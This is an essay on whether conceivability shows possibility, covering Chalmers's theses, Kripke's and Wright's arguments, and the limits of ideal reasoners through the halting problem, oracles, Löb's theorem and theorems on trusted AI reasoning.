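Arnauld's beginner thought he could conceive of something impossible, so a defender of Hume's principle has to say what conceiving involves. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed an influential answer in 1993. *Ideal Negative Conceivability and the Halting Problem*, by Martínez, explains that on Yablo's account a statement is conceivable for me when I can imagine a world that seems to me to make it true. For example, I conceive of pigs flying by imagining particular animals in the air and taking the scene to be one in which pigs fly.

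On this account, I can be wrong in two ways. The situation I imagine may contain a hidden contradiction, or it may be coherent but not make the statement true. The beginner probably makes the second mistake. He imagines an ordinary right triangle and assumes that its longest side is 6 centimetres, though nothing he pictures determines the length.

Yablo says that a statement is inconceivable for me if it seems to me false in every world I can imagine. He also allows for statements that are neither conceivable nor inconceivable, because a person cannot tell either way. The standard example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Christian Goldbach posed it in 1742, and nobody has yet proved or disproved it, according to Explaining Science (2019, updated November 2026). I can imagine a computer printing an enormous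 even number with the message that it is not the sum of two primes. But the computer could be faulty, so I have not imagined a situation in which the conjecture is false.

### Chalmers's three distinctions

David Chalmers, probably the best-known living defender of conceivability arguments, thinks people conflate several ideas when they call a statement conceivable, and he draws three distinctions to separate them.

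A statement is prima facie conceivable for someone if it seems conceivable to them after some thought. It is ideally conceivable if no better reasoning could overturn this. Chalmers illustrates the difference with the grim reaper paradox. A man is alive at noon, and infinitely many reapers are waiting for him. One will kill him at 1 p.m. if he is still alive, another at 12:30, another at 12:15, and so on, with the time after noon halving for each reaper. The story is prima facie conceivable because each reaper seems conceivable, which makes the whole story seem conceivable too. It is not ideally conceivable, because further reasoning reveals a contradiction. The man cannot survive until any moment after noon, because some reaper would already have killed him, but no reaper can kill him, because another would have done it earlier.

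A statement is negatively conceivable if reasoning does not rule it out, and positively conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation that makes it true. The situation is coherent only if we could fill in any missing details without producing a contradiction. We can positively conceive of Germany winning the Second World War by imagining its armies winning certain battles. Goldbach's conjecture being false is only negatively conceivable for us. So is a creature whose experiences of colour vary along twelve dimensions, rather than three like ours, because we cannot imagine its experiences. Chalmers regards this as a limit of human concepts, since such a creature could presumably conceive of them.

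The remaining distinction is between two ways of thinking about an imagined situation. We can treat it as a way the world may actually turn out to be, or we can hold fixed what the world is actually like and treat the situation as a way things could have gone instead. A statement is primarily conceivable if we can conceive of it being true in the first way, and secondarily conceivable if we can conceive of it being true in the second. For example, reasoning alone cannot rule out that Hesperus and Phosphorus will turn out to be different bodies, so it is primarily conceivable that they are. But both are in fact Venus, and we cannot conceive of Venus having been a different planet from itself, so it is not secondarily conceivable that they are different.

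### Water and XYZ

Chalmers needs this last distinction because of Kripke's argument that some necessary truths can be known only through experience. For example, chemists had to discover that water is H₂O. Kripke holds that we use a word like "water" to talk about the same substance in every situation we describe, real or imaginary. The philosopher Hilary Putnam supported this with a story about a liquid he called XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and fills lakes and rivers but has a different chemical composition. If our lakes had been full of XYZ, Kripke and Putnam would say, they would not have been full of water. So if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else.

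Arnauld's beginner could have found his mistake by reasoning better, but someone living before modern chemistry could have reasoned perfectly and still found it conceivable that water was XYZ, because only experiments could rule this out.

Kripke answers that we do conceive of something possible in such cases, but describe it wrongly. We imagine a liquid that resembles water but is not H₂O, and mistake this for imagining that water is not H₂O. Chalmers develops this by assessing the same imagined world in two ways.

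| Statement | If our lakes turn out to contain XYZ | If our lakes, which contain H₂O, had contained XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Water is H₂O | False | True |
| Water is XYZ | True | False |
| The clear liquid in the lakes is XYZ | True | True |

Chalmers calls a statement primarily possible if it is true in some possible world considered as the actual one (the middle column), and secondarily possible if it is true in some possible world considered as an alternative to the actual one (the right-hand column). Most philosophers mean secondary possibility when they call something metaphysically possible. "Water is XYZ" is primarily conceivable and primarily possible, but it is neither secondarily conceivable nor secondarily possible. The inference from conceivability to possibility therefore withstands this example, as long as both are primary or both are secondary.

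This defence establishes only primary possibility, which is often too weak to support the conclusion a philosopher wants. Chalmers thinks Descartes's argument fails for this reason. Even if I can coherently conceive that I will turn out to have no body, it follows only that this is primarily possible, just as it is primarily possible that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. My mind could still be physical, just as Hesperus is still Phosphorus. Chalmers's own argument about zombies needs extra premises to avoid the same problem.

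### Two theses and the gaps between them

Chalmers's main claims are the following, both of which Sepetyi (2017), in *The Conceivability-to-Possibility Entailment*, quotes:

- **The positive thesis:** "Ideal primary positive conceivability entails primary possibility."
- **The negative thesis:** "Ideal primary negative conceivability entails primary possibility."

He thinks the positive thesis is almost certainly true and the negative thesis very likely true. The negative thesis is stronger, because reasoning does not rule out anything we can coherently imagine.

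Chalmers begins his case for the positive thesis with the uses of possible worlds. Philosophers use them to explain what people's thoughts mean, what follows from what, and how people reason about what would have happened. To explain how a physicist compares rival laws of gravity, we need worlds with different laws, even if some philosopher insists that the laws could not really have been different. So we need a set of worlds that matches what is coherently conceivable, whether or not all of them are "really" possible. Chalmers argues that this set can do everything we want possible worlds to do, and that we have no reason to believe in a separate, smaller set of "really" possible worlds.

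The positive thesis fails only if there is what Chalmers calls a strong necessity, a statement that is true in every possible world even though the best reasoner could coherently imagine it being false. Some theists think that God exists necessarily but that reasoning alone cannot prove it, and some philosophers think that the actual laws of nature are the only possible ones. Chalmers replies that these views are more controversial than the thesis they are supposed to refute. He is right that they are not clear counterexamples, but his own argument mostly shows that a large set of worlds is useful for explaining how we think. Someone who believes that possibility depends on the nature of things, and not on how anyone thinks, can accept this and still doubt that all of those worlds are possible.

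The negative thesis is harder to defend, because Chalmers admits that some statements may be ideally negatively conceivable without being positively conceivable. Such statements could arise if a complete description of the world left some truths open. Suppose there is a precise number of hairs that separates bald people from everyone else, and that no amount of reasoning could reveal it. Then even if we knew everything else about a man with 20,000 hairs, we could not rule out either that he was bald or that he was not. We would be imagining the same situation under two descriptions, one of which would be impossible. Chalmers thinks it more plausible that there is no such number, in which case the question of whether the man is bald has no answer. He says something similar about moral claims. If two people could agree on every natural fact, reason perfectly, and still disagree about whether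 eating animals is wrong, he suspects that neither would be strictly right.

Another source is the claim that the world has features no possible mind could conceive of. This goes further than McGinn, who thinks some truths are beyond human minds. Nobody could imagine a situation that made the claim true, because imagining the features would mean conceiving of them. But it is hard to see how reasoning could rule the claim out. If there could be such features, the case does not threaten the negative thesis, though some possibilities are then unimaginable. If there could not be, and no reasoning could show this, the negative thesis is false. Chalmers says he is unsure about such cases.

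Sepetyi objects that the theses are empty. He says that if "ideal" reasoning means reasoning that infallibly tracks what is possible, Chalmers is only telling us that the possible is possible. Chalmers replied by email that the definition need not mention possibility, because a statement is ideally negatively conceivable whenever its negation is not a priori. Sepetyi answered that this is just what "logically possible" means. But his answer assumes that metaphysical possibility is the same as logical possibility. Theists who believe in a necessary God whose existence reasoning cannot prove deny this. People who understand the theses disagree about them for reasons like these, so the theses are not empty.

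### Conjectures with two conceivable answers

Mathematics provides a clear test of whether conceivability shows possibility, because most philosophers agree that mathematical truths are necessary. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is either necessarily true or necessarily false. We can't rule out either answer, so both are prima facie negatively conceivable, but only one is possible. Anyone who infers that both are possible is right about one and wrong about the other, so on open questions of this kind the inference is no more reliable than tossing a coin.

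Several questions of this kind had been answered by the end of 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that, apart from some zeros mathematicians already understood, a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero only at points on a particular line. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. For more than 150 years nobody could rule out a zero off the line, even though such a zero was impossible all along.

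The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the whole space and the zero point. A Hilbert space of this kind is an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space, where the rotation of a globe is a simple example of an operator that maps a line, the globe's axis, into itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by Claude that one operator of the kind in question has no such subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found that the Lean version of the proof passed three independent proof checkers and concerned the right kind of space. So it was never possible for every operator of this kind to have such a subspace.

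The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was also false, as the mathematician Gil Kalai reported in November 2026 after OpenAI released an AI disproof. The conjecture is about how many edges we must follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another. On a tesseract, which has eight three-dimensional faces, four edges are always enough, because we can label each corner with four binary digits so that each edge changes one digit. The conjecture was that, in any number of dimensions, the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed power of the number of faces. But for any fixed power, some shape needs more edges.

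These results also show that no simple rule would have told people which answers were possible. People would have been wrong about the Riemann hypothesis if they had assumed that exceptions to a mathematical pattern are always possible, and wrong about the other two if they had trusted the patterns.

Chalmers can reply that nobody had positively conceived of either answer before there was a proof, and that at most people had imagined mathematicians announcing one. Imagining an announcement does not show that the result is possible, as the history of the invariant subspace problem illustrates. In 2023, the mathematician Per Enflo posted a paper arguing that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. Anyone who had earlier imagined this announcement had imagined something possible, since it happened, but the result itself was impossible. The successful proof, by contrast, describes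 a particular operator, which others can now study. Chalmers also points out that philosophers who use conceivability arguments usually rely on positive conceivability rather than on an inability to rule something out.

This reply protects his theses from these examples, but it does not show that careful positive conceiving is reliable. Chalmers mentions Frege, whose work on the foundations of arithmetic implied that for any condition, there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. Frege had good reasons to believe this, and he still believed it after years of reflection. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. Such a collection would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, so it cannot exist.

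Chalmers thinks it is extremely rare for an idea to seem coherent after careful reflection and yet contain a contradiction. Sepetyi objects that we cannot know this, because we are not ideal reasoners. We can count only the contradictions that somebody has found, and others may be too subtle for any human to notice. Sepetyi is right that the small number of known cases is weak evidence about how many remain undiscovered.

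Goldbach's conjecture creates a further difficulty for the negative thesis. If the conjecture is false, anyone with enough time could prove that by finding an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes and checking every pair of smaller primes. But if it is true, there may be no proof of it from any axioms we accept. Its falsehood would then be impossible, but we could not prove that. Chalmers answers that a mind without our limits might settle the matter by considering all the numbers at once. If even such a mind could not settle some mathematical questions, perhaps about infinite sets, he suggests that those questions have no determinate answer. His theses therefore depend on what kinds of reasoner are possible, and Martínez argues that reasoners who work like computers are not enough to support them.

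### Does the positive thesis defeat itself?

Mizrahi and Morrow, in *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?*, argue that the positive thesis implies its own falsehood. One of their arguments can be put like this:

1. Suppose that the positive thesis is true.
2. It is ideally, primarily and positively conceivable that the thesis is necessarily false.
3. So, by the thesis itself, it is possible that the thesis is necessarily false.
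4. If it is possible that something is necessarily false, it is false.
5. So the thesis is false, which contradicts step 1.

Step 4 comes from S5, a widely used system of modal logic in which every possible world is possible relative to every other. So if a statement is necessarily false in one world, it is false in all worlds, including ours.

To support step 2, Mizrahi and Morrow describe a perfect deity inspired by Baruch Spinoza's philosophy. The deity controls every event, has all its attributes necessarily, and always acts as those attributes require. If such a deity existed, nothing could have happened differently. People could still coherently imagine things happening differently, so they could conceive of impossible worlds.

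A defender of the thesis should deny that this deity is ideally conceivable. Chalmers says the same about any god that exists necessarily. A world without a god seems coherent, so conceiving of a god that had to exist would mean conceiving of a coherent situation that is impossible. Chalmers believes that reasoning alone can show that no such situation exists. If he is right, better reasoning would reveal that the description of the deity makes no sense.

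Goldbach's conjecture shows why step 2 requires more than a description in which we notice no contradiction. If that were enough, we could replace "the thesis" with "Goldbach's conjecture" in steps 2 to 4 and prove that the conjecture is false, then change "false" to "true" and prove that it is true. Mizrahi and Morrow say they think they can conceive of the deity, as some medieval Catholic thinkers did. This is some evidence that the deity is prima facie conceivable, but their argument needs ideal conceivability.

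So they have not refuted the thesis, but the reply is awkward for its defenders. If something as easy to describe as the deity can be incoherent without most people noticing, the situations that defenders use in their own arguments may be incoherent too.

In their other argument, Mizrahi and Morrow imagine beings whose judgements about possibility are systematically distorted. Even after ideal reflection, these beings would agree that some impossible things are possible, such as a particular object having been made of a different substance. Mizrahi and Morrow conclude that the thesis would be false in a world with such beings, so conceivability cannot be conclusive evidence of possibility.

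A defender can say that if the beings' judgements are distorted, their reflection is not ideal. Mizrahi and Morrow expect a reply like this and say that it makes the thesis trivial by refusing to count anything impossible as conceivable. The thesis would be trivial if we could detect bad reasoning only by first finding out what is possible, but the beginner's friends could correct his mistake about the triangle with a diagram and some arithmetic. The example of the object is also the wrong kind, because the thesis is about primary possibility. We discover by experience what an object is made of, so mistakes about whether it could have been made of something else concern secondary possibility.

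### Wright's more cautious principle

Many philosophers think that conceivability is evidence of possibility but not proof of it. Wright (2018), in *Counter-Conceivability Again*, examines one such principle, which he calls the Counter-Conceivability Principle and compares to Hume's. It says that if someone has what seems to be a lucid and detailed conception of how a statement might be false, this is a good but defeasible reason to think that it could be false, and hence that it is not necessary. Wright thinks that Kripke relied on this principle in a famous argument about pain.

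Suppose that pain is the firing of certain nerve cells, called C-fibres. By the reasoning about water, pain would then necessarily be C-fibre firing. But people seem able to conceive of being in pain when no C-fibres are firing. When people thought they could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, Kripke could say they were imagining something that only resembled water. He saw no way to say the same about pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. He concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres, or any other physical state.

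Wright thinks we can conceive of impossible things in other ways. Kripke holds that nobody could have had different biological parents. Yet Wright can imagine discovering tomorrow that he came from another planet and that the couple he calls his parents adopted him. When he thinks "I", he does not pick himself out by his appearance or any other feature, so he is not confusing himself with a lookalike. He also describes a sceptical mathematician who, even after Wiles's proof, vividly imagines finding a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

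Wright is replying to the philosopher Bob Hale, who says the mathematician imagines only what would happen if people *believed* there was a counterexample, picturing his colleagues' shock and Wiles's embarrassment but not the numbers. Wright answers that the mathematician's idea of a counterexample is precise enough for him to recognise one if he saw it written down. Hale's argument is stronger. Given time to check, we could all recognise an even number that is not the sum of two primes, but that does not help us imagine a situation that contains one.

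Hale's explanation works less well for pain. He suggests that we may be imagining a world where people merely believe that pain is something other than C-fibre firing. But, as Wright says, we seem to imagine the pain itself, and it is hard to see how someone could have misleading evidence that they are in pain.

Wright concludes that people can lucidly conceive of impossible things, even in detail. This can happen in two ways. The conception may contain a contradiction too subtle for someone with an ordinary grasp of the concepts to notice, as with the mathematician. Or the concepts may omit or misrepresent part of the nature of the things they refer to. The everyday concept of water leaves out its chemistry, so we can imagine water that is not H₂O. Someone who thinks that pain is physical can say that our concept of pain, which we get from feeling it, leaves out its physical nature. Wright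 admits that it is puzzling how pain could have both a felt and a physical nature, so he has not shown that this view is true. But he has shown that Kripke's argument needs a reason to think that feeling pain tells us everything essential about it.

Chalmers could accept much of this. Someone could have exactly the experiences Wright imagines having and really come from another planet. If we treat that person's situation as the actual one, "I come from another planet" is true, so it is primarily possible. The Superman story therefore counts against inferring that Wright himself could have had different parents, but not against Chalmers's positive thesis.

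Wright also suggests that we could treat things as possible until we have reason to think they are not. This cannot be right for mathematics, where we would have to call both the truth and the falsehood of Goldbach's conjecture possible, knowing that one of them is not. It is more reasonable when we know enough about a thing's nature to expect to notice an obstacle. We know a good deal about what reasoning involves, so being able to conceive of a mind that reasons as we do but makes fewer mistakes is fairly good evidence that such a mind is possible. But we know almost nothing about how a mind with concepts beyond all human learning would work, so our description of one would probably seem just as coherent even if something in the nature of thought ruled it out.

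## The ideal reasoner, and what ideal conceivability needs

Chalmers's theses are about ideal conceivability, which depends on what the best reasoning would find. The simplest way to explain this would be in terms of what an ideal reasoner, with none of our contingent limits of memory, time, attention and concepts, could conceive of. But Chalmers admits that such a reasoner may be impossible, or even incoherent, because for every possible reasoner there may be a better one. If so, "the ideal reasoner" is like "the largest whole number", a phrase we understand but that describes nothing.

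Whether the worry is justified depends on what makes one reasoner better than another. In computability theory, which studies what programs can work out, one reasoner is more powerful than another if it can answer all the same questions and some others. Mathematicians have proved that there is no most powerful reasoner in this sense.

### Telling which programs stop

A program could check the even numbers greater than 2 in order and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would run forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and stop eventually if the conjecture is false. Anyone who could always tell whether a program will stop could therefore find out whether the conjecture is true.

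No program can always tell. The proof, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, has four steps:

1. Suppose that a program called Tester can always tell. We give it the text of any program and an input for that program, and it correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a second program, called Contrary. It takes the text of any program, uses Tester to find out what that program would do with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If Tester prints "stops", Contrary runs forever. If Tester prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
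3. Give Contrary its own text. It uses Tester to find out what Contrary will do with this input, and then does the opposite.
4. So Tester is wrong about Contrary, which contradicts step 1. There can be no such program as Tester.

Contrary is like the man who hears a forecast of whether he will raise his hand and then does the opposite. A faster computer or a cleverer programmer would not help, because the proof applies to every program, whatever its length or speed.

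### Oracles without end

In 1939, Turing imagined a machine that could do more than an ordinary machine because it could consult an oracle. According to *Alan Turing*, he declined to say how an oracle works, except that it "cannot be a machine". Suppose an oracle correctly tells us whether any ordinary program stops. We could then settle Goldbach's conjecture by asking only whether a program that looks for exceptions, and stops if it finds one, ever stops.

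We could also write programs that consult the oracle as they run. None of them could always determine which programs of this kind stop. The proof is the same as before, because if one of them could, we could write a new version of Contrary that used it and then did the opposite of what it predicted. Only a second, more powerful oracle could determine which of these programs stop, and we would need a third for programs that consulted the second.

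The second oracle could answer questions that the first might not, such as whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13. We could write a program that goes through the whole numbers and asks the first oracle, for each one, whether a search for a larger pair would ever stop. The program stops if the oracle ever answers no. We then ask the second oracle whether the program stops. If it does, there are only finitely many twin primes.

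| Programs | A question they could certainly settle | What they cannot always tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | Is 8,051 prime? | Which ordinary programs stop |
| Programs with the first oracle | Is Goldbach's conjecture true? | Which programs with the first oracle stop |
| Programs with the second oracle | Are there infinitely many twin primes? | Which programs with the second oracle stop |

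A reasoner could have all the numbered oracles at once. By the same proof, it could not always tell whether a program that uses all of them stops, so there is a level above this one too. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, lists further levels.

A program at a given level either stops or runs forever, so there is exactly one correct set of answers for the next oracle to give. We can therefore define every level precisely, even though no human could do an oracle's work. The levels also require no unfamiliar concepts, since all the questions are about which programs stop.

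Chalmers was therefore right to worry, at least about reasoners of this kind. But a reasoner could still be ideal for a particular subject. A statement in ordinary arithmetic contains only finitely many phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number", and each requires at most one more oracle. So a reasoner with all the numbered oracles could settle every question in arithmetic. But it could not always settle questions about programs that consult its own oracles.

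### Could a mind do an oracle's work?

An oracle that only supplied answers would be no more a reasoner than a book of answers is. But we can imagine a machine that works out the answers itself by running faster and faster. Its first step takes a minute and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To find out whether an ordinary program ever stops, the machine runs the program and turns on a light if the program stops. If the light is still off after two minutes, the program runs forever.

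This differs from the story of the grim reapers, though it may seem as suspicious. In that story no reaper could be the first to kill the man, whereas the light comes on at most once, and at a definite step if it does. The machine cannot always predict what other machines of the same kind will do.

The laws of nature probably rule this machine out. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could compute anything that a physical machine could, however intelligent the machine. As far as we know, everything physical obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer could simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps much more slowly.

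The machine might still be metaphysically possible. But our main reason to think so is that we can conceive of it, and we cannot rely on that if we need such machines to explain what ideal conceivability is.

### Ever stronger theories

A reasoner might hope to avoid oracles by adopting new axioms. Here a theory is a list of axioms that a computer can generate, together with everything that follows from them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So if we accept a theory, we can strengthen it by adding the statement that it is consistent.

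Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939, is about what happens when we keep doing this. We might start with Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers:

- **T₀** is Peano arithmetic.
- **T₁** is T₀ plus the statement that T₀ is consistent.
- **T₂** is T₁ plus the statement that T₁ is consistent, and so on.
- **T_ω** combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the other numbered theories. (Mathematicians use ω for the first position after all the whole numbers.)
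- **T_ω+1** is T_ω plus the statement that T_ω is consistent.

Turing wanted to know whether every truth would be proved somewhere in such a sequence, and he got a result that looks impressive. If a true statement says that every number passes some test a program can carry out, then some version of the sequence proves it by T_ω+1. Goldbach's conjecture, if true, is such a statement.

There are different versions because, to state in arithmetic that T_ω is consistent, we have to describe its axioms, and we can do that in many ways. In a simplified example, we describe them as "all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, plus the axiom that 0 = 1 if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes". If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the extra clause adds no axiom, so the description is correct. We then add to T_ω the statement that the theory with these axioms is consistent. The new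 theory proves Goldbach's conjecture, because an exception would make 0 = 1 an axiom and the described theory inconsistent.

We have learned nothing about Goldbach's conjecture, because to know that we had described T_ω correctly, we would already have to know that the conjecture was true. Turing saw this and wrote that his theorem "as usual is of no value". In *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, Welch calls the results of Turing's paper equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to him.

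In 1962, the logician Solomon Feferman took the idea further by adding a stronger principle at each stage (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*). A theory may prove that 0 passes some test, that 1 passes it, and so on for every number, yet be unable to prove that all numbers pass. If the next theory can prove that the earlier one has a proof for each number, Feferman's principle lets it conclude that all numbers pass. He showed that with this principle, every truth of arithmetic can be proved in some version of the sequence.

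This is as close as a theory can come to checking all the numbers at once. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes how Feferman's proof imitates a rule of inference with infinitely many premises, one for each number. But the proof requires a "carefully selected" way of describing the stages, which Feferman chose using Turing's trick.

Feferman also proved that the sequence can be continued along a single path that reaches every truth of arithmetic. But, as Walsh explains, identifying such a path is harder than identifying those truths.

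These results weaken Chalmers's suggestion that if humans cannot know some truth of arithmetic, this may be because we cannot continue a sequence like Turing's for long enough. The sequences do not have to be very long. Pakhomov and colleagues show, for example, that if there are infinitely many twin primes, some version of Feferman's sequence proves it by stage ω + 1. The difficulty is knowing which version to trust, and a reasoner whose only advantage over us was the ability to count further would be no better at that.

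### Is there a set of all truths?

We could instead define an ideal reasoner as one who knows every truth. In 1984, the philosopher Patrick Grim argued that there is no set of all truths, which seems to leave such a reasoner with nothing to know. His argument relies on Georg Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members. For example, a set of three truths has eight subsets, if we include the empty set and the whole set. For truths, the argument goes roughly as follows:

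1. Suppose that there is a set of all truths.
2. For each of its subsets, there is a truth about whether that subset includes the truth that snow is white. Call this truth the subset's label. Different subsets have different labels, because the labels are about different things.
3. Some labels may belong to the subsets they are about, and others may not. Let *R* be the set of all the labels that do not.
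4. *R* has a label too. If the label belongs to *R*, then it is one of the labels that do not belong to their own subsets, so it does not belong to *R*. If it does not belong to *R*, then it meets the condition for belonging, so it does.
5. This is a contradiction, so there is no set of all truths.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied that knowing everything does not require a set of everything known. A being is omniscient if, for every proposition, it knows whether that proposition is true. Similarly, mathematicians can say that every set has more subsets than members, even though there is no set of all sets. Grim answered that a similar argument without sets raises a problem for any claim about all propositions. Plantinga pointed out that this argument would also need claims about all propositions, so if Grim were right, he could not state his own conclusion.

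Plantinga's reply shows that Grim has not refuted omniscience, but it leaves open how to make sense of talk about absolutely everything. Still, ideal conceivability does not need an omniscient reasoner. To find out whether Goldbach's conjecture is ideally conceivable, we would only need to consult somebody who could settle that question, whatever else they did not know.

### Proving that a stronger reasoner is right

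Even if there is always a better reasoner, a weaker one might be able to prove that the better one is reliable and then rely on its verdicts. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult. It states that if a theory proves "if this theory proves *S*, then *S* is true", then the theory already proves *S*. It follows from Gödel's theorem:

1. Suppose that a theory *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true".
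2. Add the axiom that *S* is false. The enlarged theory proves that *T* does not prove *S*.
3. If *T* does not prove *S*, then *T* is consistent with *S* being false. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So the axiom that *S* is false contradicts *T*.
5. Therefore *T* proves *S*.

Suppose a machine designs a successor that approves a bridge only after finding a proof in *T* that the bridge will stand. The first machine also reasons in *T*, and wants to prove in advance that its successor's approvals will be correct. To do this, it has to prove, for each bridge, that the bridge will stand if *T* proves that it will. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for bridges that it can already prove will stand. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* points out that this defeats the purpose, because the machine wanted to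 leave those proofs to its successor.

A successor with a stronger theory is no easier to approve. The stronger theory proves everything that *T* proves, so approving all its proofs would mean approving all of *T*'s too. The first machine could approve a successor with a suitably weaker theory, but each generation would then need a weaker theory than the last.

This is the Löbian obstacle. Researchers at MIRI, an institute that studied how machines might safely improve themselves, worked on it because a machine can't foresee the decisions of a more intelligent successor, just as Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, so it has to reason about them abstractly. MIRI's *New report* summarises an argument by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that formal proof is the best available model of such reasoning, although real machines are unlikely to rely on it entirely. According to *A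 simple model of the Loebstacle*, the strongest attempts to avoid the obstacle lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination, because each machine trusts its successors to do whatever it is putting off.

The obstacle arises only when an agent demands proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch some basic results about when such agents can preserve their properties over time. People also trust better judges without proof, as Deep Blue's opponents did after watching it win.

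It is harder to establish a record of success in judging what is possible. If a better reasoner tells us that some strange kind of mind is impossible, we cannot confirm this by waiting to see whether one appears, because most possible things never exist. The reasoner's record in mathematics, where we can check its proofs, would be some evidence that it judges possibility well, but weaker evidence that it judges imagined situations well when there are no proofs to check.

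### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A recent theorem shows that a weaker reasoner can sometimes answer a question that a stronger one cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that can answer a question or abstain. They define three properties:

- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a false answer.
- Some people **trust** a system if they assume that it is accurate.
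- A system has **human-level reasoning** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest case, the system always answers when someone asks whether a program stops, even if the answer is "don't know". We write a program called Rebel that first asks the system whether Rebel stops. Rebel then runs forever if the system answers "stops", and stops immediately if it answers anything else.

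An accurate system cannot answer "stops", because that would make the answer false. It must respond some other way, so Rebel stops. People who trust the system can reach this conclusion by the same reasoning, but the system can never give it as an answer. Rebel resembles Contrary, except that the system is allowed to abstain, so the result is a question it cannot answer rather than a contradiction.

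The same thing happens with time limits. For any number of steps, there is a program that will not stop within that many steps, and people who trust the system can prove this in a few lines. The system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly that many steps itself. For a limit of a billion billion steps, a system that takes a billion steps a second would have to run for about 32 years.

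Allowing some errors does not remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and, unless they abstain, give probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth. For any such system, there is a program that stops with probability at least 99%, but the system must always abstain about it. We could build an improved system that answers correctly about Rebel, but then we could write a new Rebel that consults the improved system.

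This does not show that people reason better than machines. People have strictly proved only that Rebel stops *if* the system is accurate, and the system could print that conditional statement too. It cannot then rely on its own accuracy to answer "stops", because that answer would make Rebel run forever.

People face similar problems. Suppose Alice never signs a false statement, and somebody hands her a card that reads "Alice will never sign this card". If she signed it, it would be false, so she never will, which makes it true. Bob can sign it, even if he is much less intelligent than Alice. But if Bob also never signs false statements, he can't sign a similar card about himself.

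The definition of human-level reasoning is also extremely demanding. A system that proved every theorem mathematicians have ever proved would still fail if it abstained on one program written to defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results are about the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

A single contrived failure matters more for the idea of an ideal reasoner. If being ideal means being able to answer every question correctly, then no reasoner whose answers other programs can consult is ideal. This problem is stranger than the lack of a highest oracle, because a reasoner doesn't need a superior mind to answer the question about Rebel, as long as Rebel does not consult it.

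### Justification that nothing could defeat

Chalmers offers a way to define ideal conceivability without an ideal reasoner. A statement is ideally conceivable if some possible thinker finds it conceivable and no better reasoning could defeat that thinker's justification. For example, someone who has found no factors of 91 may think it conceivable that 91 is prime, but multiplying 7 by 13 would defeat their justification. Nobody, however intelligent, could defeat the justification for believing that 7 times 13 is 91.

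This definition works even if there is always a better reasoner. There is no largest whole number, but 7 is still greater than 5, and no discovery about larger numbers will change that. Similarly, the first oracle would settle Goldbach's conjecture, and every more powerful oracle would give the same answer. Alice's card doesn't undermine the definition either, because somebody else can settle whether she will sign it.

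The definition still depends on which reasoners are possible and what counts as better reasoning. If all possible reasoners work like computers, there may be a truth of arithmetic, perhaps Goldbach's conjecture, that none of them could prove. In that case the negative thesis would be false.

A defender of the thesis might point out that another reasoner could start with that truth as an axiom. That reasoner would be right, but this is Turing's trick again. For any truth, we can imagine somebody who assumes it from the start. If such people count as better reasoners, ideal conceivability has nothing to do with reasoning. Otherwise, we need to know which axioms a reasoner is justified in accepting.

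Chalmers deliberately does not say what makes reasoning better, and suspects that any full account would be open-ended. But he points out that we rely on the same notion when we talk about knowledge, because we do not say that someone knows something if better reasoning would defeat their justification for believing it. This is a fair defence of the notion in easy cases. We can tell that somebody knows 91 is not prime without a theory of good reasoning, but we are much less sure what an ideal reasoner would accept about infinite sets.

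Two excellent reasoners might disagree permanently. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle it. One mathematician might accept a further axiom that implies the hypothesis, and another might accept one that implies it is false. Neither could defeat the other's justification with an argument the other would have to accept.

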